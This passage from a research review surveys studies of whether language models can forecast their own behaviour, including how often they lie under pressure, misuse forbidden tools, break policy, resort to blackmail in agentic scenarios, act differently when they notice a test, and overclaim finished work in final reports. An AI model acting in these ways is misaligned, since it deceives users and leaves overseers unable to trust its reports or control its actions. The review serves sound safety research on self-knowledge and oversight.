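Zeng and colleagues' August 2026 benchmark uses a dummy predictor throughout and covers more kinds of question. It draws on school mathematics, short programming problems, questions designed to expose social bias, and requests that may be unsafe. Many of the questions involve an edit to the prompt, such as an added hint or a warning that the user may be malicious.

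| What the model must state | Form of the answer |
|---|---|
| Whether an edit would change its answer | Yes or no |
| How likely an edit is to change its answer | Probability |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | Choice |
| Which part of the prompt affects its answer most | Choice |
| An edit of its own that would change its answer | Text |
| Its full output | Text |
| How often its output would have a certain feature | Probability |
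| How likely it is to answer correctly | Probability |
| The confidence it reported when it answered earlier | Probability |

Among 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average skill, at +0.147 on a scale where 0 means matching the dummy predictor and 1 is the maximum. The average somewhat overstates the models' skill, because the dummy predictor scores zero by definition on the two formats that require text. A model that averaged 0.5 on those two formats and only matched the dummy on the other seven would have an average skill of 0.11. More capable models did not reliably do better. On yes-or-no questions about edits, some small and mid-sized models showed more skill than several stronger ones. Rewording the questions changed average scores by at most 0.02.

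A strong model can get an arithmetic problem wrong when an incorrect note is added to it. In one problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. Zeng and colleagues added a note saying that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset was 497 pounds. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three.

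In a separate conversation, the researchers showed each model both versions and asked whether its answer would differ. All three said no, explaining in similar terms that they would trust the stated relationship over the note. This prediction was correct for Claude's usual answer but wrong for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. When those two solved the problem, their reasoning treated the note as an instruction to use the recorded figure. Their predictions described how a careful solver would handle an inconsistent note and did not indicate how the two models differed from Claude.

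The coding case from the previous section follows a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 put its rate of using built-in functions at 0.92, but the measured rate was 0.20. The code had to find the deepest level of nesting in groups of parentheses. Claude reasoned that programmers almost always use the built-in function "max" to track the deepest level. It mentioned updating the value by hand with a comparison, but treated this as rare. Its code used the comparison in four of five samples. The prediction scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 0.48, while an uninformative guess of 0.5 would have scored 0.91.

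Claude also made the opposite mistake, overestimating the effect of an instruction. A prompt about a jigsaw puzzle included two instructions: to give the time in hours, and to make the answer smaller than the calculation suggested. Claude ignored the second instruction in all five samples, but chose it when asked which part of the prompt mattered most to its answer. The instruction to use hours mattered most, because removing it changed the answer every time.

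Zeng and colleagues tested whether models have an advantage in explaining themselves. They trained small models to estimate how often edits would change an answer, then had them predict each other. As mentioned earlier, Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but an advantage for self-prediction did appear between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

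Zeng and colleagues mostly tested different things from Binder and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The advantage that Binder and colleagues found in 2024 was in predicting properties of very short outputs. They found no advantage in predicting whether a hint or challenge would change an answer, which is close to what Zeng and colleagues tested. Zeng and colleagues also used models much smaller than Llama 70B, and self-prediction may require more ability than those models had.

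### Predicting an answer without writing it first

A model that can write before it replies can easily predict its answer by writing the answer out and then reading it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, call this text-based self-simulation and try to exclude it by forbidding written reasoning. In one of their four tasks, a model predicts a particular word among the first ten of its response. In another, it identifies which of five similar questions led to a response it had given. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021), without fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't adjust for how alike the models are, so the objection about resemblance applies here too.

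Their most relevant result for long tasks is about decisions made after reasoning. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and measured how often it chose each option when it reasoned first and when it answered immediately. They also had it predict, again immediately, what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate answers were.

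Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its later decisions. The request for a prediction may instead have led the model to give a more careful immediate answer. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives this explanation some support, because the request spread that model's attention over more of the dilemma. Asking GPT-5.2 what AI models in general would choose after reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations.

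Ackerman avoided asking for predictions at all. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, describes a game in which a model hears that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to choose a different one. To succeed, it must work out what it would have said. Since a new prompt can change an answer by itself, a control version says only that the earlier response was lost. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an earlier report on the game, measures success as

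lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control)

A model could also raise its change rate by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to its decisions. Ackerman checked for each of these. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed a pattern on both sets of questions that none of these behaviors could explain, and the effect was modest.

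When the aim is only to learn the answer, a model can send the prompt to a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly failed to predict what they would have decided in a different situation. When given a tool to send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, they could get an actual response instead of guessing.

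### From one answer to a long run

An agent could use the same tool to predict its next step. Before the agent in the login repair edits a file, the harness could send the current history to several fresh copies of the model and count how many choose the same edit. This would take a few model calls and measure the behaviour directly. It would not work for step 200, because the copies would first need the results of the previous 199 steps.

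Self-simulation within the network seems even less likely to work for predicting actions in long tasks. The best evidence for it comes from outputs of one or two words, and models failed to predict the main character of a short story they would write. Zeng and colleagues also caution that their benchmark doesn't cover long context, tools, memory or changing user goals.

The failures may carry over to long tasks more readily than the successes. Long tasks contain many statements like the note about Alex's weight. For example, a comment in the login code might say that sessions expire after an hour when the code sets them to a day. An agent could say beforehand that it would trust the code over such a comment, as GPT-5.5 said it would trust the arithmetic, and then follow the comment during the task.

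Still, a model that predicts single answers poorly might predict its general tendencies well. For example, it might fail to predict whether a particular objection will make it abandon a correct answer, but correctly predict that it does so more often on some subjects than on others. Blandfort and Pawar treat predicting tendencies as a separate ability from simulating the response to one prompt.

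## Can models predict how often they will misbehave?

A developer could ask a model how often it would lie under pressure or use a forbidden tool. The answer would be useful if the model gave higher rates for situations where it misbehaves more often. In a broad test of this ability published in September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts about themselves were weak, and no more accurate than their forecasts about AI agents in general.

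Six of their nine evaluations measure misbehaviour: giving way to a user's pushback, choosing wrong answers for extra points, lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking a company's policy, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other three cover demographic bias, exam accuracy and how often an agent passes a customer to a human. The twelve models are six small and mid-sized ones and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted twice, once with reasoning and once without. The researchers compared fifteen ways of predicting the rates. They used one part of the data to choose each method's wording, wrote down the results they expected, and then scored every method once on a frozen, held-out test set.

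### One rate from start to finish

The pushback evaluation uses questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Each of the exam's 57 subjects is a condition, meaning a situation with its own rate. The model answers 20 questions on a subject such as astronomy, and the user then insists that a different option is right. If the model answers 16 correctly and then gives up four of those answers, its rate for astronomy is 25%.

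The researchers get a forecast by describing the situation and asking the model in how many of 100 such cases it would switch to the user's option. The model replies with a whole number. In a second version, which gives the model more information, it sees each exam question together with the user's objection and predicts its own response. The average of these predictions is its forecast for the subject. The researchers collect forecasts for the 23 subjects in the test set and correlate them with the measured rates.

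Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, which scores zero because it cannot rank the subjects. When Llama could see the exact questions, its forecasts correlated with its behaviour at 0.20, less than the other models' average rates did (0.37).

### What more information adds

The table gives average correlations over all models and evaluations.

| What the forecast is based on | Whose behaviour the question is about | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
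|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own rates in other situations | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, answered by the other models | Each of those models itself | 0.35 |
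| The other models' measured rates | No question asked | 0.53 |

More information clearly helps, but even with the exact questions, the typical forecast reaches only 27% of its noise ceiling. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you" doesn't appear to make forecasts worse. The general wording did slightly better, but the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance.

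The 0.35 for the other models' answers is partly due to averaging, because the errors of several forecasters tend to cancel out. A fairer comparison is whether a single model's forecasts fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. When shown the exact questions, a model made forecasts that correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' at 0.25. The researchers also had six models read one another's records. A model did no better with its own record (0.24) than with another model's (0.25).

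One result could reflect some self-knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for the other models' behaviour, forecasts based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the remaining variation in behaviour. Most of this correlation came from the demographic bias and pushback evaluations. But any careful reader of the questions could also have predicted some of that variation, so the result does not prove self-knowledge.

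Models may be able to predict how often they will misbehave but avoid admitting it. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways to make an admission easier. In one, the model stated only how many behaviours on a list it would show, so it never had to admit to a particular one. The rates recovered from these counts had an average correlation of zero with behaviour. In another, they asked the question in slang and added that models do this all the time. That worked for Llama 4 Maverick on tool misuse, with a correlation of 0.47, but the other models still denied everything or gave answers with no useful pattern.

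Models predicted their behaviour better when asked which of two described situations was more likely to lead them to misbehave. Their choices correlated with behaviour at 0.22, almost as strongly as forecasts based on the exact questions. A model that would answer 0% for each situation separately must still pick one. These checks make concealment an unlikely explanation for most of the failure, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

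### A flattering shift

Models forecast less misbehaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Averaged over the six kinds of misbehaviour, the difference was 15 percentage points when the models had only a description of the situation and 9 points when they saw the exact questions. The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the forecasts made from a description. A negative number means the forecasts were too low.

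| Behaviour | Error when asked about "you" | Error when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to pushback | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing wrong answers for points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 |

On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, the models forecast rates 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents in general, so they were not simply choosing lower numbers for themselves. The researchers present this comparison as a description of the data because they made it after seeing the test results.

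The less flattering forecast was sometimes less accurate. When the behavior was choosing wrong answers to earn points, models were almost exactly right on average about themselves but far too pessimistic about AI agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, forecasts missed by an average of 25 points for the question about "you" and 27 for the question about AI agents in general. The general question produced much less bias because its errors fell in both directions, but the errors were about as large.

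The wording "would you" may cause part of the shift. In a follow-up test with six models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was about "you", compared with 49% when it was about AI agents in general and otherwise unchanged. Models often answered the first question with a policy, such as "I would not", and the second with an estimate of how often such things happen. A policy is closer to a statement of intention than to a forecast, and a model could answer "In how many cases would you do this?" with either.

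Models predicted less misbehaviour when it was described more plainly. Given a vague description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast that it would choose the overvalued answer 75% of the time. When told that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, it forecast 0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecast fell from 44% to 8%.

### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar compared small and frontier models on four evaluations without tools. When the models forecast their behaviour from a description, the frontier models were only 0.02 more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. When they saw the exact questions, the correlation between forecast and behaviour was 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The frontier models' forecasts also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own behaviour.

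This is weak evidence that size makes no difference. The researchers had hoped to show that any advantage was below 0.05, but the interval is too wide. Models with better exam results also tended to forecast better from a description (a correlation of 0.48), but with only twelve models this could be chance. A larger set of frontier models might reveal a real gain, which would count as better self-knowledge only if it exceeded the gain on the general question.

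### Tasks with tools

In one evaluation, the model works as a customer service agent for an airline. It has a policy of about 1,300 words, tools that change a reservation database, and a simulated customer who keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The software does not block forbidden changes, so whether the agent breaks the policy depends on its choices. Models differ greatly in which requests lead them to break the policy. About 97% of the measurable variation is specific to the model, compared with 4% for exam accuracy, so a model with accurate self-knowledge could report a lot about its own behavior.

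The forecasts were still poor. When models were given the opening state of the task, their forecasts about themselves had a correlation of 0.11 with their behaviour, and their forecasts about AI agents in general had a correlation of −0.09. This gap is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because each model has only seven test conditions. Other models' forecasts about themselves also correlated better with a model's behaviour than either of its own forecasts did, at 0.24.

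The forecaster cannot see what the customer will say next, and a run can last up to 40 steps. A model might correctly predict that it would give in after a fourth angry message but fail to predict that the customer would send one. It might also predict the whole conversation correctly but be wrong about its own response. Either error would give the same low correlation. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) also reports that a model sometimes attempts a harmful call early in a run, then refuses later. In such a run, a correct forecast of the model's first action would be misleading about how the run ends.

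The forecaster gets much more information in the agentic misalignment scenarios, including the instructions and the full set of emails, about 12,000 characters in all. Anthropic published these scenarios in 2025 to test whether agents with access to company email would resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die when their goals were under threat. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the models that misbehaved in this research score well on ordinary safety tests. Models still forecast rates close to 0% for themselves, and the forecasts were 33 points too low on average. The difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction explains these errors less well, because the forecaster has most of what the agent will see.

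For these scenarios, testing the model's behaviour predicted its misbehaviour better than asking it did. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from a short description, then measured how often the tested model misbehaved in them. These rates had a correlation of 0.56 with the rates in the original scenarios. When the writing model could also see the original scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.27, because it copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that led to misbehaviour. The method also did poorly elsewhere, with an average correlation of 0.14 over the nine evaluations, so an overseer could not assume that invented scenarios were a good substitute for real ones.

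### Models that never misbehave

Five of the twelve models, including both versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, never misbehaved in the agentic misalignment scenarios, so the researchers had to leave those results out.

Leaving out the models that never misbehaved removes the cases in which "I would never do that" was correct. In the tool misuse evaluation, an agent under growing pressure can use a forbidden tool that works as well as the safe one. Given a description of each situation, all twelve models forecast that they would use the forbidden tool 0% of the time. Nine of them sometimes used it, and their average error was −42 points. The other three never did, and including them would reduce the average error to about −32 points. Because all twelve models gave the same forecast, the forecasts did not help distinguish the two groups.

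A model may also have a measured rate of zero because it noticed the test. The forbidden tools in some of these evaluations are conspicuous, and the researchers did not control for models recognising the test. If a model behaves well for that reason, its forecast of 0% will look accurate, but both the forecast and the measured rate may be too low for real use.

### Studies in which self-reports predict behaviour

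Many earlier studies used questionnaires about general traits, which mostly failed to predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour and sometimes correlated negatively with it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found negative correlations even within single models, some of which were less likely to act on the statements they agreed with more strongly.

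A questionnaire designed for language models did little better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-reports with human ratings of their behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.09. Given the reliability of the ratings, the correlation could have reached 0.55 to 0.78. How verbose the models said they were correlated only weakly with how many words they wrote (0.12).

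Broad traits predict specific actions weakly even in people, so Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that they were the wrong thing to ask models about. In a June 2026 study of 11 models, they instead made each question about one behaviour in one setting, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular gambling game. They asked these questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

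| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence to the evidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Deferring to another opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

General personality traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 with behavior on the first three tasks, even when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. Specific questions therefore predicted behavior better. But when the questions and tasks were in separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear positive relationship across the pooled tasks.

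The researchers traced the collapse on deference to a change in behaviour. The models gave fairly similar self-reports in both arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but how much they deferred in one was unrelated to how much they deferred in the other (−0.02). For Qwen3 235B the correlation was −0.96, so the settings in which it deferred most with the questionnaire in view tended to be those in which it deferred least without it. Assigning each model a persona made its self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make its behaviour match them.

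On the fourth task, models with a stronger stated intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped associations. Someone who had first measured the direction of a reliable negative relationship could still use it for prediction. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar on pushback, where some models rated themselves strongest on the subjects where they gave way most. Learning the direction from past data and correcting for it helped a few methods on that evaluation but slightly lowered the average accuracy of most methods.

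### Do the two studies conflict?

Models mostly do not predict how often they will misbehave. The two studies come closest to testing the same behaviour on deference, where both found almost no relationship between separate conversations (0.03 for Blandfort and Pawar, −0.07 for Kocielnik and colleagues).

The two studies correlate different things, so the 0.53 for confidence is less of a disagreement than it looks. Blandfort and Pawar vary the situation and test whether a model can predict where it will behave worse. Kocielnik and colleagues keep the task the same, vary settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and the randomness of sampling, and test whether the settings that change a model's reports also change its behavior. Llama 3.3 70B could therefore score 0.66 in the June study and 0.01 on forecasts from a description in the September one without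 the two results contradicting each other.

A correlation of the second kind can arise without self-knowledge, because the separate conversations still had the same system prompt. A prompt that encourages caution could make a model both describe itself as cautious and act cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a shared cause produces the report and the behaviour. They did not ask the models about AI agents in general, so their results cannot show whether the reports were specific to the model. That may not matter to a developer who wants to know whether a new system prompt makes a model more careful, but predicting the situations in which the model will lie requires the kind of forecast that Blandfort and Pawar tested.

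### A comparison with people

People also predict their own conduct too favourably. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) found that people overestimated how often they would act generously but predicted others' behaviour considerably more accurately. In one of the studies, described in *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013), 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil for a cancer charity. The students predicted that 56% of their peers would buy one, but only 43% did.

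As with models, another forecaster with a little information could predict people's behavior about as well as they could themselves. In a study of voting, people's predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted, compared with 0.48 for predictions by peers who knew five facts about them. The models' correlation was far lower, at 0.04, but it was measured across different situations for one model rather than across different people in one situation.

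A later experiment by Balcetis and Dunning is a closer parallel. Students read about a research assistant who spills a box of jigsaw pieces. They said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They predicted that being in a group would reduce helping among other students from 72% to 50%, but the actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. The students knew that the situation mattered but did not apply this to themselves, much as Llama forecast 0% for every exam subject.

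People and models may mispredict their own behaviour for different reasons. Dunning argues that people give too much weight to their own intentions and character when they predict what they will do. Epley and Dunning found that people readily used base rates to predict others but were reluctant to use them for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that their usual training does not reward them for tracking their own tendencies. If so, a model would have to learn its tendencies from a record of its behaviour or from further training, because it has no existing self-knowledge to draw on.

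## Can agents predict whether they will succeed?

Agents usually overestimate their chance of success. Their estimates tend to be a little higher for tasks they go on to complete, so the estimates are still somewhat useful to someone with records of past runs. Estimating success requires less self-knowledge than predicting misbehaviour, because success depends a lot on how hard the task is.

### Estimates made before the work

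In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software. The changes averaged 107 lines across four files, and a run could take about 15 minutes. Before each run, a second agent built on the same model read the task and the code and estimated the chance of success. This second agent could not edit files or run anything, so it could not attempt the task first.

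All three models overestimated how often they would succeed. GPT's average estimate was 70% and its true success rate was 35%, compared with 99% and 22% for Gemini and 64% and 27% for Claude. The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.62 for GPT (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75), 0.64 for Claude (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.53 for Gemini. The intervals are wide because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. They are compatible with anything from chance to a fairly useful ranking.

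In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they were more likely to solve. Newer and more capable models made better estimates only within the Claude family. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate, so the results may understate how well reasoning models can predict their success.

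Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran each of their command-line tasks 32 times, enough to tell overconfidence from bad luck. On a task involving an authentication service, the small model Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 88% and failed all 32 attempts. The much larger GLM-5.2 gave the same estimate and succeeded 26 times (81%). Across two collections of tasks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by an average of 13 and 15 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

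GLM-5.2 had the best (lowest) Brier score of the three models tested, 0.21 on the easier collection. But always predicting GLM's true success rate of 73% would have scored about 0.20. The gap was larger for the two small models, which scored 0.30 and 0.40, while always predicting their true success rates would have scored about 0.25 and 0.24. A developer who knows an agent's success rate would therefore get better predictions from that rate than from the agent's raw estimates.

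### Which contracts should an agent accept?

Overconfidence becomes expensive when an agent can decline work. Suppose a contract pays *R* for success and costs *C* for failure, and the agent's chance of success is *p*. The expected profit is

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*C*

so the agent should accept when *p* is greater than *C*/(*R* + *C*). With a $1 reward and a $1 penalty, it should accept any contract that it is more likely than not to complete.

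In an earlier forum post, *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?* (2025), the same three researchers applied this rule to models' estimates on the Python problems. They weighted the problems so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would then earn nothing on average, and a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per offer.

One way to use the estimates is to take them at face value and accept every contract with an estimated chance of success above 50%. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it accepted every contract under this rule, failed half of them and made no profit. Another way is to keep the same estimates but move the threshold to wherever profit was highest in the actual results. This raised GPT-4.1's profit to about 10 cents per contract.

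The gain is small because recalibration cannot improve the ranking. When half the contracts are within reach, the profit per contract offered is

½ × (share of feasible contracts accepted − share of infeasible contracts accepted)

A profit of 10 cents means that the agent accepted feasible contracts at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the others, such as 70% versus 50%. Even this slightly overstates the agent's performance, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same results they scored it on.

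Recalibration also helped only when the mix of contracts was neither very easy nor very hard. If an agent can complete 90% of the contracts, accepting all of them earns an average of 80 cents per contract. Declining some increases earnings only if the agent would have failed more than half of those, and a weak ranking rarely identifies such a group.

In the later paper by Barkan and colleagues, each model was offered nine contracts in a row, chose which to accept, and saw the result of each one it accepted. It was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Across 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling feasible contracts from infeasible ones.

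Sonnet 3.5 achieved this mostly by becoming more cautious, since its acceptance rate fell much more than its estimates of success. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, despite failing on half of the problems. The models' decisions were close to rational given their estimates, so their poor choices came mainly from errors in those estimates.

### A copy of the model reviews the work

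Kaddour and colleagues also asked a copy of the model to read the steps so far and give an estimate at three points in each run. Once the work was finished, they asked another copy to inspect the proposed code change and give an estimate, again without running any tests. In a variant of this review, they told the copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
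|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Only the estimates made before or during the work are forecasts. For the estimate made afterwards, an agent that did not do the work reviews the finished change. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can judge what another copy of itself will do or has done, not whether an agent in the middle of a long task knows how well it is doing.

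The reviewers were no better than the forecasters at recognising success, although they could see the finished change. Their AUROC was 0.58 for GPT (0.46 to 0.70), 0.55 for Claude (0.42 to 0.67) and 0.51 for Gemini. Each score is slightly lower than the one for estimates made beforehand, but none of the differences is statistically significant on its own.

Code that looks plausible may make a reviewer overconfident. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. The reviewer saw code that looked sensible and gave 82%, but the change failed.

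Doubts during the run were no more informative. The estimates fell over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but they fell about equally in successes and failures. Claude's estimates dropped slightly more in the runs that succeeded (by 46 points, compared with 38). At the review, Claude's average estimate rose from 17% to 61%. The reviewer saw only the task and the finished code, with no record of any difficulties during the run.

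Asking the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success. GPT's estimates fell almost equally on successes and failures, but Gemini's fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.57 and Claude's to 0.64, although with so few successes these gains could be due to chance.

In one case, a reviewer approved a one-line fix to a library catalogue with 85% confidence. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance of working. The fix failed. Looking for bugs took nearly twice as many steps and cost 52 cents per task instead of 23. Even so, Claude's Brier score after looking for bugs was 0.26, worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by always predicting 27%.

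A second opinion from a different model would not have fixed the overconfidence. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Models favouring their own work therefore cannot explain the overconfidence in general.

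### Do estimates improve during a task?

In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself to estimate its chance of success. Ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each, and gave an estimate after every call. The question stayed in the agent's context window, and the researchers told it that accurate estimates mattered more than success. This is closer to self-forecasting than a copy's judgement is, but asking after every call may also change how the agent works.

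All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, which at first helped them rank those repairs above the ones that would fail. Their confidence in the failing repairs then caught up, and by the later steps they ranked the repairs worse than after the first call. Most of the OpenAI models ranked the repairs better as they went on, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

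Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that, on average, agents overestimated their scores on long, specialised tasks, but were better calibrated when they had more information.

The working Claude agents became more confident, while the copies of Claude watching in Kaddour's experiment became less confident. The reason is uncertain because the models and tasks also differed. One possible cause is that Kaddour told the watching copies to look for signs of confusion.

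*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found clearer improvement during a task. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, controlled a simulated household robot in 100 tasks of up to 15 rounds. In each round, the model saw an image of the room, listed the task requirements it expected to meet by the end, and gave the probability that the whole list was correct. In about half of the runs, the simulator caused at least one mishap, such as making the robot drop an object.

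The eight models at first predicted almost complete success, then lowered their forecasts. All eight were more accurate after the task than before it, but they generally still overestimated how much they had done. They changed their forecasts from one report to the next only 12.5% of the time. When they did, accuracy improved by 36 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the unchanged forecasts predicted complete success.

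Misreading a single step could make the forecast worse. When a robot dropped the bread it was supposed to eat, one model concluded from the empty hand that the robot had finished eating. False reports of progress like this tended to raise confidence in an existing forecast. When they accompanied a change in the forecast, expected completion rose by 31 points on average and accuracy fell by 27.

Yang's result differs from Kaddour's partly because the agents had different evidence. A model controlling a robot can often see whether the key is on the table, and it has a record of its earlier actions. Kaddour's reviewer had to judge unfamiliar code without running it. Its later estimates might also have improved if it could have run the tests.

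The two studies also measure different things. Yang and colleagues found that the models' lists became more accurate, but their confidence in those lists hardly became more informative. Averaged over the eight models, the AUROC for using confidence to tell correct lists from incorrect ones was 0.78 before the task and 0.80 after it. An agent may therefore learn what it has achieved without getting much better at recognizing when it is mistaken.

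How well agents predict their success also depends on the type of task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, then jumped to 0.85 at the final answer. On one set of web searches, agents changed direction in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Their early confidence was often about a line of search that they later abandoned.

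Confidence was more informative halfway through command-line tasks, where the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 across three models. The researchers suggest that early actions matter more in these tasks because changes to files persist, whereas an agent can ignore an unhelpful search. Kaddour's halfway AUROCs for coding tasks were 0.51 to 0.64, so coding does not guarantee good estimates. Tasks are also easier to rank when a collection mixes very easy and very hard ones, so AUROCs from different collections are only roughly comparable.

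### Scores for finished work

In preliminary experiments for *AgentTime*, agents rebuilt programs from compiled versions and documentation, then scored their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, giving scores in the mid-90s to some programs that passed less than half of the tests.

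Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, often by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two programs that had passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests. Underrating is unusual, but it may not show better self-knowledge. Opus 5 passed about 97% of the tests on average, so it had much more room to underrate itself than to overrate itself.

On a much harder program, the source code of the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed that their scores were about 70%, but they scored 7% and 14.5%. An agent that always gave itself about 80%, however well it did, would look underconfident on easy programs and overconfident on hard ones.

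The wording of the question also changed between the two experiments. The older models had to print a score based on their "own sense of effort" as part of the task, while Opus 5 and Sol were asked "How well did you do?" in a later message. The second wording may prompt more doubt, and the older models could have read the first as asking how hard they had tried. None of the newer models in EmbodiedMonitor generally underrated its results, so there is little sign yet of a wider shift towards underrating.

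Final reports can also mislead about what an agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked twelve models to review every file in a set. The agents left some files unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. The record of each run showed which files the agent had opened, so the researchers could check its claim without relying on its confidence.

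### Correcting the estimates

The simplest correction uses past results to adjust what the agent says. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve for each model that converts its stated probability *q* into a corrected probability *q*′:

logit(*q*′) = *a* × logit(*q*) + *b*

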